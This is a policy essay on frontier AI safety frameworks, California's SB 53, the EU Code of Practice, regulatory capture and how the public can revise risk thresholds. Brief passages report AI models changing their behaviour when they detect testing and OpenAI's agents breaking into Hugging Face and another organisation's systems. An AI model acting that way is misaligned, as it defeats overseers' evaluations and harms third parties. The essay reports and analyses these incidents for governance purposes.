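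Safety frameworks lack most of these advantages. They are long, they have no common grade, and few people read one before choosing a chatbot. Customers who did read them would also have little reason to act on them, because canceling a ChatGPT subscription, unlike avoiding a dirty restaurant, barely changes a customer's own risk, in this case of dying in an engineered epidemic. If disclosure disciplines AI developers, it is more likely to do so through people who can put more pressure on them, such as legislators, investors, business customers and the researchers they want to hire.

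Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. They mainly discuss documents, such as loan papers and medical consent forms, that are supposed to help ordinary people with unfamiliar decisions. Most people do not read them, those who do often cannot use them, and each new disclosure competes with the others for attention. This criticism applies less to safety frameworks, which specialists can read on the public's behalf. But specialists still need comparable information, and the platforms' billions of statements under the Digital Services Act show that even a compulsory format does not guarantee comparability.

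### What the published frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

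Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | What a framework should contain | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown risks and work out how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts, and measurable signs that it is near the limit | 17% | 39% |
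| Risk treatment | Safeguards specified in advance, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks the decision, and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

Some of the gaps affect whether outsiders can assess the rules. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining measurable conditions. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Several measured their risks against competitors' risks, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. For loss of control, companies typically described open research questions instead of safeguards.

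The gap between the median and the best existing practice was widest in governance, where companies could borrow most from other industries. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These gaps are harder to excuse than the lack of a good test for loss of control, because appointing a risk officer doesn't require a scientific discovery.

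Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks served better as tools for companies to develop their own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. The absolute scores need some caution because the researchers measured a young industry against the practices of much older ones, and took their benchmark from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote this study. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a developer with a precise but reckless threshold might do well on some criteria. The comparison with the best existing practice is less open to dispute, because at least one company had already written each of those commitments.

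The study is good evidence that publication enables criticism, since SaferAI could not have scored secret documents. It is weaker evidence that publication improves conduct. The researchers expected public scores to put pressure on companies, but they found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. SB 53 now partly addresses this by requiring large developers to give reasons for material changes. The study predates OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, so its scores cannot show whether the law has made the documents more specific.

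### Reading the documents

Even a specific framework is hard for most citizens to judge. *Beyond transparency*, an article on governments' use of algorithms, argues that transparency promises to empower people but can leave them dependent on experts. The same could happen with safety frameworks, since a reader has to trust a biologist to judge whether a laboratory trial was demanding enough.

Lazar partly answers this objection. His standard is that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out whether the decision-making system as a whole is legitimate. It does not require everybody to understand every detail, or a company to explain every decision. Citizens can rely on experts for this, as they do with medicines, but the experts should not all work for the company. SaferAI's scores are a good example of outside expert help because readers can check the quotations behind them.

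Some recent AI models recognise when somebody is testing them and change their behaviour. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not remove this problem, so outside experts may not be able to solve it. A developer could then publish an excellent framework, follow it honestly and still report the wrong result. By contrast, a court could understand a secret sentencing algorithm if the vendor disclosed it, because the underlying statistics are simple. Rost presents his wider claim, that disclosure becomes less effective as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, as a hypothesis. He rated six forms of oversight himself, and the weakest results may reflect badly designed institutions more than the capability of the models.

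Redactions are easier to justify than vague wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police raid on a local mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the operation, so keeping it secret doesn't make the raid unjust. A developer likewise has good reason to withhold the exact questions it uses to test a model's knowledge of pathogens. It has less reason to withhold the score at which it adds safeguards, because a terrorist could do little with that number and the public needs it to judge the company's caution.

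The encyclopedia suggests that such secrecy can be compatible with publicity if the public discusses which reasons for withholding information are permissible and a procedure checks that officials stay within them. SB 53 partly does this. A developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as the reasons for them allow, and keep the full text for five years. But the developer is the first to judge its own reasons, and it does not routinely have to send the unredacted framework to the state. The EU Code is stronger here because the AI Office receives the full text.

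### Disclosure as a substitute for regulation

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure laws attract legislators because they cost the government little and provoke less opposition than substantive rules, so they can take the place of better regulation. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* makes a related criticism of SB 53. It rates the statute on ten principles and gives it no rating above "partial", which ranks higher than "vague" and "absent". SB 53 is rated partial for security, transparency and cooperation. On transparency, the analysis says that the statute requires a large volume of disclosure but does nothing to ensure that readers understand it.

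The analysis concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This is too harsh, because a large developer must also follow its framework and summarise the results of its risk assessments. Two of the ten principles, on training data and on explaining how models reason, also concern subjects outside the statute's main purpose. But the analysis is right that the vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher on safety, accountability and governance.

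The history of the two bills does not show that disclosure displaced stronger rules, because after the veto the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law at all. The danger is that a company that points to its published framework as proof of responsible conduct, or a governor who points to the statute, can make further legislation seem unnecessary.

### What else legitimacy requires

Publication gives voters and officials something definite to argue about. They could not meaningfully authorise a company's rules without it, but they would still have to authorise the rules once they were published. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk itself, or have an agency that answers to elected officials approve each developer's thresholds. Official approval alone would not be enough, as the Chinese case shows.

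Participation would let the public influence a threshold before it takes effect. Most people don't know whether an attack becomes likely when 10% or 90% of novices succeed in a laboratory trial, but they can say how much risk they would accept for faster medical research or cheaper software. Experts could then turn that answer into a test. Companies could dominate an open consultation, so the organisers would have to seek out other participants and explain what they did with the responses.

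Outsiders can contest a company's rules only if they have a way to make the company answer for them and a body that can overrule it. Rost uses a three-part test of accountability: somebody can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. Publication helps with the first part. SB 53 leaves most of the rest to the Attorney General, who can sue a company for violating its framework but probably not for writing a lenient one.

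Rost considers the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices to be strong on all three parts. Manufacturers supply the evidence, as AI developers do, but the agency decides whether a device may go on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and can order recalls. The agency had not yet authorised a generative AI device, and Rost doubts that its methods would transfer easily to systems whose outputs are so hard to validate. Still, the arrangement shows that a government can use a company's expertise without letting the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

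## Whether codification protects the leading developers

Critics of AI safety laws suspect the leading developers of supporting regulation to hold back their competitors. A law built on company practice could do this, but it could also help the leaders by sparing them stricter rules or by writing their view of which risks matter into law. The evidence that SB 53 and similar laws burden competitors is weak, but there is better evidence that these laws spare the leaders stricter rules and reflect their view of the risks.

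### How a rule can favour large firms

Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of new firms. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

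Economists now associate this argument with the term "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses it. A later assessment in ProMarket praises the article but says it claims too much. In the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate view, summarised in Conversable Economist (2022), a rule can make the public safer and still favour large firms, as drug trial requirements do, because an established company can afford trials more easily than a small innovator can. On this view, OpenAI's or Anthropic's support for a law is not evidence that the law is bad for the public.

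Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. In their model, a dominant firm competes with small firms. If a rule makes each extra sale more expensive for the small firms, they sell less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war. A mandatory product standard, for example, might cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

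Most of the cost of a safety framework doesn't fit this model well, because writing the document costs about the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. A fixed cost helps the leaders mainly if it makes competitors close or discourages new ones from entering the market.

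Macedoni and Weinberger found signs that large firms understand this. They used machine learning to classify the positions companies took in more than 20,000 US lobbying reports. A firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than one at the 25th with the same amount of capital. The relationship was strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mainly fixed. Industries with more regulation also lost more small firms, though the researchers caution that this does not prove regulation caused the closures.

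Leading developers can also benefit when a legal standard refers to their methods. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the EU Code defines best practice by what the most advanced providers accept. A newcomer with a different method may have to persuade a regulator who knows only the established one.

Expertise gives the leaders influence even earlier, because few people outside these companies have worked on a frontier model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's federal blueprint leaves CAISI to develop several missing tests and definitions with the companies it will measure. Anthropic also published a model transparency framework, which CSIS notes was explicitly intended to inform the debate over state bills. Legislators did not simply copy it, since SB 53 requires developers to describe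 how they protect unreleased model weights, while Anthropic's proposal had no security measures.

### One compliance cost at three sizes

To illustrate with invented figures how the revenue threshold works, suppose that writing a framework, running the assessments and publishing the results costs any developer $2 million a year, and that the short report SB 53 requires from smaller frontier developers costs $50,000.

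| Annual revenue | Cost if everyone has the full duties | Cost under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 million, or 20% of revenue | $50,000, or 0.5% |
| $500 million | $2 million, or 0.4% | $50,000, or 0.01% |
| $20 billion | $2 million, or 0.01% | $2 million, or 0.01% |

Without a threshold, the smallest developer would bear a burden 2,000 times as heavy as the largest, relative to revenue. SB 53 removes most of that difference by applying its full duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The developer with exactly $500 million is therefore exempt. With one dollar more, it would owe $2 million, a burden 40 times as heavy as that of the $20 billion company. The remaining disadvantage falls on medium-sized challengers, though a cost of 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to stop one from growing.

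Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains, so a large company can't avoid the duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

Measuring the compliance burden against revenue also exaggerates it for a start-up. A company with $10 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 operations must be spending investors' money. If training costs $100 million, the full $2 million for compliance would equal 2% of that. The exemption still matters, but computing power is a much greater obstacle to entry than paperwork.

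### What the companies asked for

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Later criticised its technical mandates | Andreessen Horowitz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Eventually endorsed | Endorsed before the final vote | Safety groups sponsored; several business groups opposed |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Supported | Opposed | |
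| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed |
| EU Code (2025) | Signed | Signed | Meta refused; xAI signed only the safety chapter |

In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competitiveness. It warned of a "patchwork of state laws" and suggested that states deal with matters such as hiring bias and deepfakes instead. Senator Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also asked Newsom to veto the bill, calling its requirements premature.

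In March 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would relieve AI companies of "overly burdensome state laws" (Fortune (2025)). But Gizmodo reports that OpenAI later endorsed California's law, and by May 2026 it was lobbying other states to pass similar ones. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes these as laws "the industry can live with" and explains that OpenAI turned to the states because Congress was deadlocked.

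Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 earlier, on 8 September 2025, writing that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It also asked for additions to the bill, including more detail about safety tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. Legislators had just removed such a power from the bill.

Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended. Some of these groups may not have had time to respond to the final changes.

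In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over an Illinois bill, SB 3444. OpenAI supported the bill, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability even if their models caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Such a law would protect the leading developers far more directly than a duty to publish a framework. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that by June, OpenAI's federal blueprint included liability for severe harm with no blanket exemption.

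Both companies endorsed SB 315, the Illinois law that requires audits, though technology trade groups opposed it. Schweikert reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that legislators modelled the bill on California's and New York's laws at the urging of industry lobbyists. OpenAI wrote in the Daily Herald that it had engaged with Illinois policymakers "as the bill took shape". Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety plan, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that the company supported audits.

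According to Forkast, OpenAI also endorsed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, when both bills were already awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. The endorsement came too late to change either bill's text, though OpenAI may have lobbied on them earlier.

Less is known about lobbying over the EU Code, where the signatures reveal only which companies could accept the result.

Macedoni and Weinberger's theory explains part of this record. SB 1047's penalties would have risen with the cost of training a model, so the largest developers had the most to lose. SB 53 mainly imposes fixed costs, which the leaders can easily afford. In the theory, however, large firms want regulation because it pushes weaker competitors out of the market, and exempting small firms removes that benefit. A simpler explanation is that the leaders preferred a law they could already comply with to a stricter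 one or to fifty different state laws.

Stigler's theory fits an earlier proposal better. In 2023, according to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models, which would have let the state decide who could enter the market. None of the American laws that followed requires a licence.

### Start-ups and open-weight developers

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, made the most detailed case that SB 1047 would entrench the leading developers. Large software companies have "armies of lawyers", it wrote, but start-ups spend most of their money on computing and would have to hire outside counsel. It argued that the $100 million cost threshold offered start-ups little protection, because several that it had invested in had raised more than that to train models. The bill also covered some modified versions of other companies'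 models. R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* uses the same economic argument to explain why technology companies call for AI regulation.

SB 53's revenue threshold addresses much of this complaint, but it does not help a large developer that publishes its model weights. Many safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, such as monitoring conversations, blocking customers and restricting access to trusted users, work only while the developer hosts the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot reliably do any of these things, and it cannot recall copies.

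Andreessen Horowitz objected that the version of SB 1047 then before the legislature required developers to be able to shut down even models outside their control. The firm argued that open models should be encouraged because they increase competition and let governments and the public examine them.

Supporters of safety laws can reply that an open release is harder to regulate because its dangers are harder to reverse. If a published model turns out to help with biological weapons, the developer can't add a filter to every copy. A rule that burdens open releases more may reflect this difference in risk rather than favouritism towards companies that keep their weights secret.

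SB 53 is fairly lenient towards open models. It treats making a model available for copying or modification as a normal form of deployment, protects only unreleased weights and requires no shutdown mechanism. An open-weight developer can base its framework on filtering training data and testing the model before release. The developer may also have fewer incidents to report, since it sees less of what users do.

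The EU Code is more demanding because it may require a company to restrict or withdraw a model whose risk has become unacceptable. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk also depends on computing power, not revenue, so a small company can cross it. Mistral AI, an open-weight developer, still signed the whole Code.

### The comparison with data-protection law

The best-known evidence that a technology law strengthened large companies comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply in 2018. Research summarised by ABC 17 News found that concentration among websites' technology suppliers rose by 17% within a week of that date, as websites dropped smaller ones. It also found that profits fell by 12% at small IT firms and by 4.6% at large ones.

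These figures are weak evidence of the direct cost of SB 53. The GDPR applies to businesses of every size, including small firms that can hardly avoid handling personal data, while SB 53 places its main duties on only a few large developers. A change within one week may also fade or grow later, and lower profits do not necessarily mean a firm loses customers.

The websites' behaviour is more relevant because they were customers moving business to larger suppliers, and exempting small AI developers would not stop their customers from doing the same. A bank choosing a chatbot might prefer a developer whose framework an independent auditor has checked. To win the contract, an exempt start-up might then need to pay for a framework and an audit that the law does not require of it. Nobody has yet measured whether SB 53 has this effect, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028.

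The leaders also bear burdens that exempt competitors avoid. The Midas Project has repeatedly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and developers that publish detailed commitments risk such accusations. The law attracted Anthropic because it would create "a level playing field", on which other large developers would bear similar burdens. This helps Anthropic, but it also protects the public from developers competing to disclose less.

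### A weak rule in place of a stronger one

The large developers gained more from what legislators left out. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology lobbying weakened SB 53. One concession to opponents, listed in the committee's analysis, barred California's cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier models. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

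A company benefits from such changes even if they don't harm its competitors. It can also cite the resulting law to argue against a stricter one. A national rule that displaced state law would make this protection much stronger. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that under OpenAI's blueprint, the state laws could disappear before the federal tests and auditors exist.

The record so far does not show that a modest law always blocks a stronger one. Illinois added audits, with the leading developers' support, less than a year after California had dropped them. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own only if the federal rule is at least as strict. The leading developers also disagree about how far regulation should go. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal system in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed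 its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint could not stop a release.

### Market position and the choice of risks

A law that leaves competition unchanged can still adopt the leading companies' view of which dangers matter. The California committee's analysis described many risks from frontier models, including lost jobs, damage to privacy, mass manipulation and the dominance of a few large companies. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers none of these. CSIS found similarly narrow lists in the other American bills it compared, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

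Critics concerned with discrimination or labour see the frameworks' focus on risks such as pathogens as a more serious problem than the cost of compliance. A start-up can hire a lawyer to help it comply, but such a framework does not help a worker whom an AI system unfairly rejects.

However, the leading developers' opponents share much of this view. The groups that sponsored SB 53, some of them among OpenAI's harshest critics, also wanted protection against catastrophes. Legislators can address other harms in separate laws, as Colorado did for AI in hiring and lending. The narrow list becomes harder to defend if Congress adopts it as the national standard and prevents states from passing such laws.

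## Which judgments have been fixed, and who can change them

Judgments that legislators wrote into a statute are slower to change than those they left to companies. Extending SB 53 to discrimination or lost jobs would require the Legislature to pass another law, but a developer can adopt a more lenient threshold for biological weapons at any time and then has 30 days to publish its reasons.

### Where the categories and numbers came from

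The table gives an early source for each judgment, though some may have older ones.

| Judgment | Early source | Who made it | Where it ended up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks are severe risks | White House commitments, July 2023 | Companies and the Biden administration; drafter unknown | EU Code, July 2025; SB 53, September 2025 |
| Loss of control is a severe risk | The same commitments, which mention models that copy themselves | Companies and the Biden administration | EU Code; SB 53 |
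| Manipulation is a severe risk | OpenAI's framework, December 2023, under the name persuasion | OpenAI, which dropped it in April 2025 | EU Code only |
| Developers set capability thresholds | METR's proposal and Anthropic's framework, 2023 | A nonprofit and a company | EU Code; SB 53 |
| 10^25 operations | AI Act, 2024 | EU legislators | AI Act |
| 10^26 operations | Executive order, October 2023 | President Biden | SB 53; New York and Illinois laws |
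| $1 billion in damage | New York and California bills, 2025 | State legislators | SB 53 |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Amendments to SB 53, summer 2025 | California legislators | SB 53 |
| Discrimination | White House commitments, July 2023, as a research topic | Companies and the Biden administration | An example in the EU Code; left out of SB 53 |
| Concentration of power | Public debate | Critics of large AI companies | An example in the EU Code; left out of SB 53 |
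| Lost jobs | Public debate | Critics, including labour groups | Left out of both lists |

Much of the American part of this table comes from President Biden's executive order, which required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its concern was models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Eight months later, California's SB 53 became law with the same threshold and a very similar list of dangers, and New York and Illinois then adopted the threshold too.

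The claim that companies wrote the law is weakest for the numbers, because governments chose all of them. It is stronger for the format of capability thresholds, which was added late to California's bill. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, explains that committee amendments in July 2025 added the thresholds to the required documents, drawing on the report by Bommasani and colleagues. The idea came from METR and Anthropic and reached the statute through that expert report, which the governor had commissioned.

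While the bill was still before the Legislature, its casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 within two months. A less visible change narrowed what counts as one catastrophe. In July the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final text mentions only a single incident. If a model ran thousands of small frauds over a year, with no meaningful human oversight, and stole $1.5 billion in total, the July version would probably have counted them as one scheme. Under the law as passed, a developer could argue that no single fraud came near the $1 billion threshold.

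Lost jobs fit the statute even less well. If employers used a model to replace 100,000 workers, nobody would have died in an incident and no property would have been damaged. The EU Code lists "economic security" among its examples of possible systemic risks. A provider could interpret that to cover mass unemployment but is not required to.

### The routes for changing them

| What would change | Who starts the change | How long it takes | What say the public has |
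|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's framework under SB 53 | The developer | No minimum; publication with reasons within 30 days | None beforehand; criticism afterwards |
| A provider's framework under the EU Code | The provider | Review at least every 12 months; update to the AI Office within five business days | None required |
| SB 53's definitions of covered models and developers | The Department of Technology recommends; the Legislature decides | Yearly recommendations, the first due by January 2027; no deadline for the Legislature | Written comments; elections |
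| SB 53's list of risks, harm figures and duties | A state legislator | Almost nine months for SB 53 itself | Hearings; elections |
| The EU Code | The Commission and its AI Office | Nine months for the first safety chapter | Consultation on drafts |
| The 10^25 threshold | The Commission | No fixed schedule | Indirect, because the European Parliament or member states can object |
| Harmonised standards to replace the Code | The Commission asks standards bodies to write them | Probably three years or more | Comments through national standards bodies |
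| A federal law | A member of Congress | No fixed schedule; Congress has passed none so far | Hearings; elections |

California's yearly review of SB 53 covers only three definitions, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025): frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Department of Technology can recommend that the law apply to more companies, but the statute does not require it to assess whether 50 deaths is the right figure, whether the list of risks is complete, or whether developers' thresholds are strict enough.

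Anyone could contribute to the first review through an online form. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the form had a field for each of the three definitions and one for optional input. The department would consider only comments sent before 1 June 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so anyone whose view of the law changed because of the attack had already missed the deadline, although the department had until 1 January 2027 to deliver its report.

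Legislators had considered a stronger arrangement in the July 2025 bill, which would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. He would also have had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly if he found that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The September amendments replaced his power to redefine the term with recommendations from the department, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amendments also removed his duty to report on smaller developers. The enacted findings state that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", but they don't make anyone responsible for deciding when that time has come.

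Leaving the decision with the Legislature is defensible because its members answer to voters, and because an Attorney General who could bring new companies under the law would be deciding whom he may later sue. It also causes delay, because a recommendation has no effect until both houses and the governor agree to it. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that suits the purposes of SB 53, so Congress could influence California's thresholds without preempting them.

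The EU's rules for updating a company's safety framework are more demanding than California's. SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework once a year and update it "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to reassess its framework sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for instance after a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not). The signatory must assess both whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why.

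How the Code itself will be updated is less certain. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked the Commission to set up regular reviews, for example every two years, with input from independent experts and others. These could be shorter than the original nine-month drafting process. They also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately, "but only in very rare and exceptional cases". Emergency updates would let the EU respond to a newly discovered danger within days, but they would also let officials skip consultation when companies and critics would most want to be heard. That is a good reason to keep them rare, and perhaps to make each one expire unless a normal review confirms it.

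Harmonised standards could reopen every judgment in the Code, including the choice of four compulsory risks, because a company that followed a standard would no longer need the Code to show compliance. Members of the public can comment on a draft standard, but few will know it exists. Those who do would have to use a discussion of testing methods to argue about how much risk of an epidemic is acceptable.

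### Evidence that early choices freeze

Codification may freeze early judgments because later lawmakers start from the forms, categories and experts already in place. The advisers behind SB 53 also worried about timing, warning that the chance to establish effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely" (TIME, *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*).

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, predicts that California's first decisions will shape how the state manages risk for years, including how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. The prediction is untested because the law has been in force for less than a year, but it concerns choices that rarely attract attention. If officials accept short, general frameworks in the first two years, a developer can later treat a demand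 for more detail as a new burden.

The Carnegie report's list of contributors also shows how few people have shaped this area of law. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also an author of the 2025 report that SB 53 was meant to implement. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led that 2025 report, helped write the Carnegie report, and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Another author has moved to the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The Carnegie report discloses all these moves, which do not show that anybody slanted the advice. People with the right knowledge are scarce, and both companies and governments want to hire them. But when such a small group shares an assumption, such as that developers should define the thresholds, it may go unchallenged for a long time.

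California tested this in the autumn of 2026, when Governor Newsom asked four people who had not led the 2025 report for advice. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names them as Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They challenged the assumption about thresholds, and the state's resulting report recommended that California, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards.

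They did not widen the list of harms. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that the new report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out automated discrimination, job loss and threats to children's safety or mental health. The report's co-authors replied that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to examine models for other harms later. That is plausible for discrimination, because an auditor can give a model matched job applications and compare the results. It is much less plausible for job losses, because they depend on how employers use a model, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

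The category stayed the same when the experts changed, which is better evidence that it has been fixed than the Carnegie authors' careers are. But there are other explanations. Newsom had asked for advice on the state's AI safety laws after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, and a panel with that task would naturally concentrate on catastrophes. He had also signed separate bills in September to protect workers and children from AI.

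The panel's report did add one danger, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human help. The state would gain the power to limit it. OpenAI already tracked AI self-improvement in its framework, and Anthropic had a threshold for automated research. The EU Code also mentions models that create or improve other models. The idea was widely discussed in 2026, so the panel may not have taken it from the companies. Still, the leading developers already recognised this danger, and the proposal did not add any harms that their frameworks had left out.

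### Evidence that the law stays flexible

Defenders of procedural laws think freezing judgments in law is the lesser danger. If a statute requires a company to write and follow a plan but does not dictate its content, the plan can improve as knowledge does. AEI favours mandatory transparency for this reason, and Ziosi and her co-authors write that California's approach "combines flexibility with independent accountability".

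Companies have changed their documents since 2025. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI brought manipulation back in a new legal document because the EU Code required it. These revisions show that companies can still change the content, and can weaken it as easily as strengthen it. OpenAI's revision is the clearest case of a company adding a risk, and it followed from a category fixed outside the company.

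The laws themselves may also be open to change. Illinois added audits to California's model within a year. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported on 18 September that Governor Newsom had ordered recommendations by 16 November, including on shutting down dangerous models, a requirement in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The state's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, met the deadline.

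Its proposals would change who makes several of the decisions that SB 53 leaves to developers:

- The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency throughout a model's development.
- Auditors would need a state licence, and officials might assign them to companies so that developers no longer choose who examines them.
- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days now.
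- Officials could order an immediate shutdown if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model.

According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order under the last power would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance, so the law would build in revision by a public authority.

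Even OpenAI wanted SB 53 amended. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked for a duty to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. OpenAI's own agents had done this. The amendment would have covered such incidents without letting the state set general standards, so most decisions could have stayed with the company.

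None of the state's proposals is binding until the Legislature acts. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Judging by the evidence so far, public officials can reopen SB 53's most basic choice, which is who decides. Reopening it took a run of alarming incidents and a governor expected to run for president, and the statute's yearly review would not have covered that choice.

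### Flexible for the company, slow for the public

When defenders of SB 53 call a framework flexible, they mean that its content can change without a new law. A very flexible framework can still be hard for the public to revise. The public can revise a rule only if the people it affects can propose a change, get an answer, and turn to somebody with the power to impose the change.

Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous only when 90% of novices succeed in a biological trial. If the company's leaders decide that this is too strict, they can raise the figure to 95% immediately and have until the following month to publish their reasons. A California resident who thinks 10% would be safer can write to the company, but it need not reply. The Department of Technology's review does not cover where the threshold is set, and the Attorney General cannot easily sue over a lenient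 one. The resident can also ask her state senator for a bill, which might become law nine months later if the governor signs it.

By then the company may have rewritten the framework twice. It might lower its threshold to 50% while the bill is in committee, making the bill seem unnecessary, and raise it again after the bill fails. SB 53 would require the company to explain both changes but would not prevent either.

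If a company's staff discover that a model is more dangerous than they thought, they shouldn't have to wait for a public hearing before tightening the rules. A law could therefore let a developer strengthen its framework at once but require notice, or an agency's consent, before it weakens one. It would be difficult to decide which changes weaken a framework. OpenAI described its narrower reading of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex as a clarification, and Anthropic could say the same of its revised threshold for automated research. Somebody outside the company would have to make that judgment, which is an argument for the kind of agency that SB 53 lacks.

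Speed in a public body does not solve the problem either, as China's quickly revised standards show, unless citizens can replace the regulators.

### Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and citizen panels

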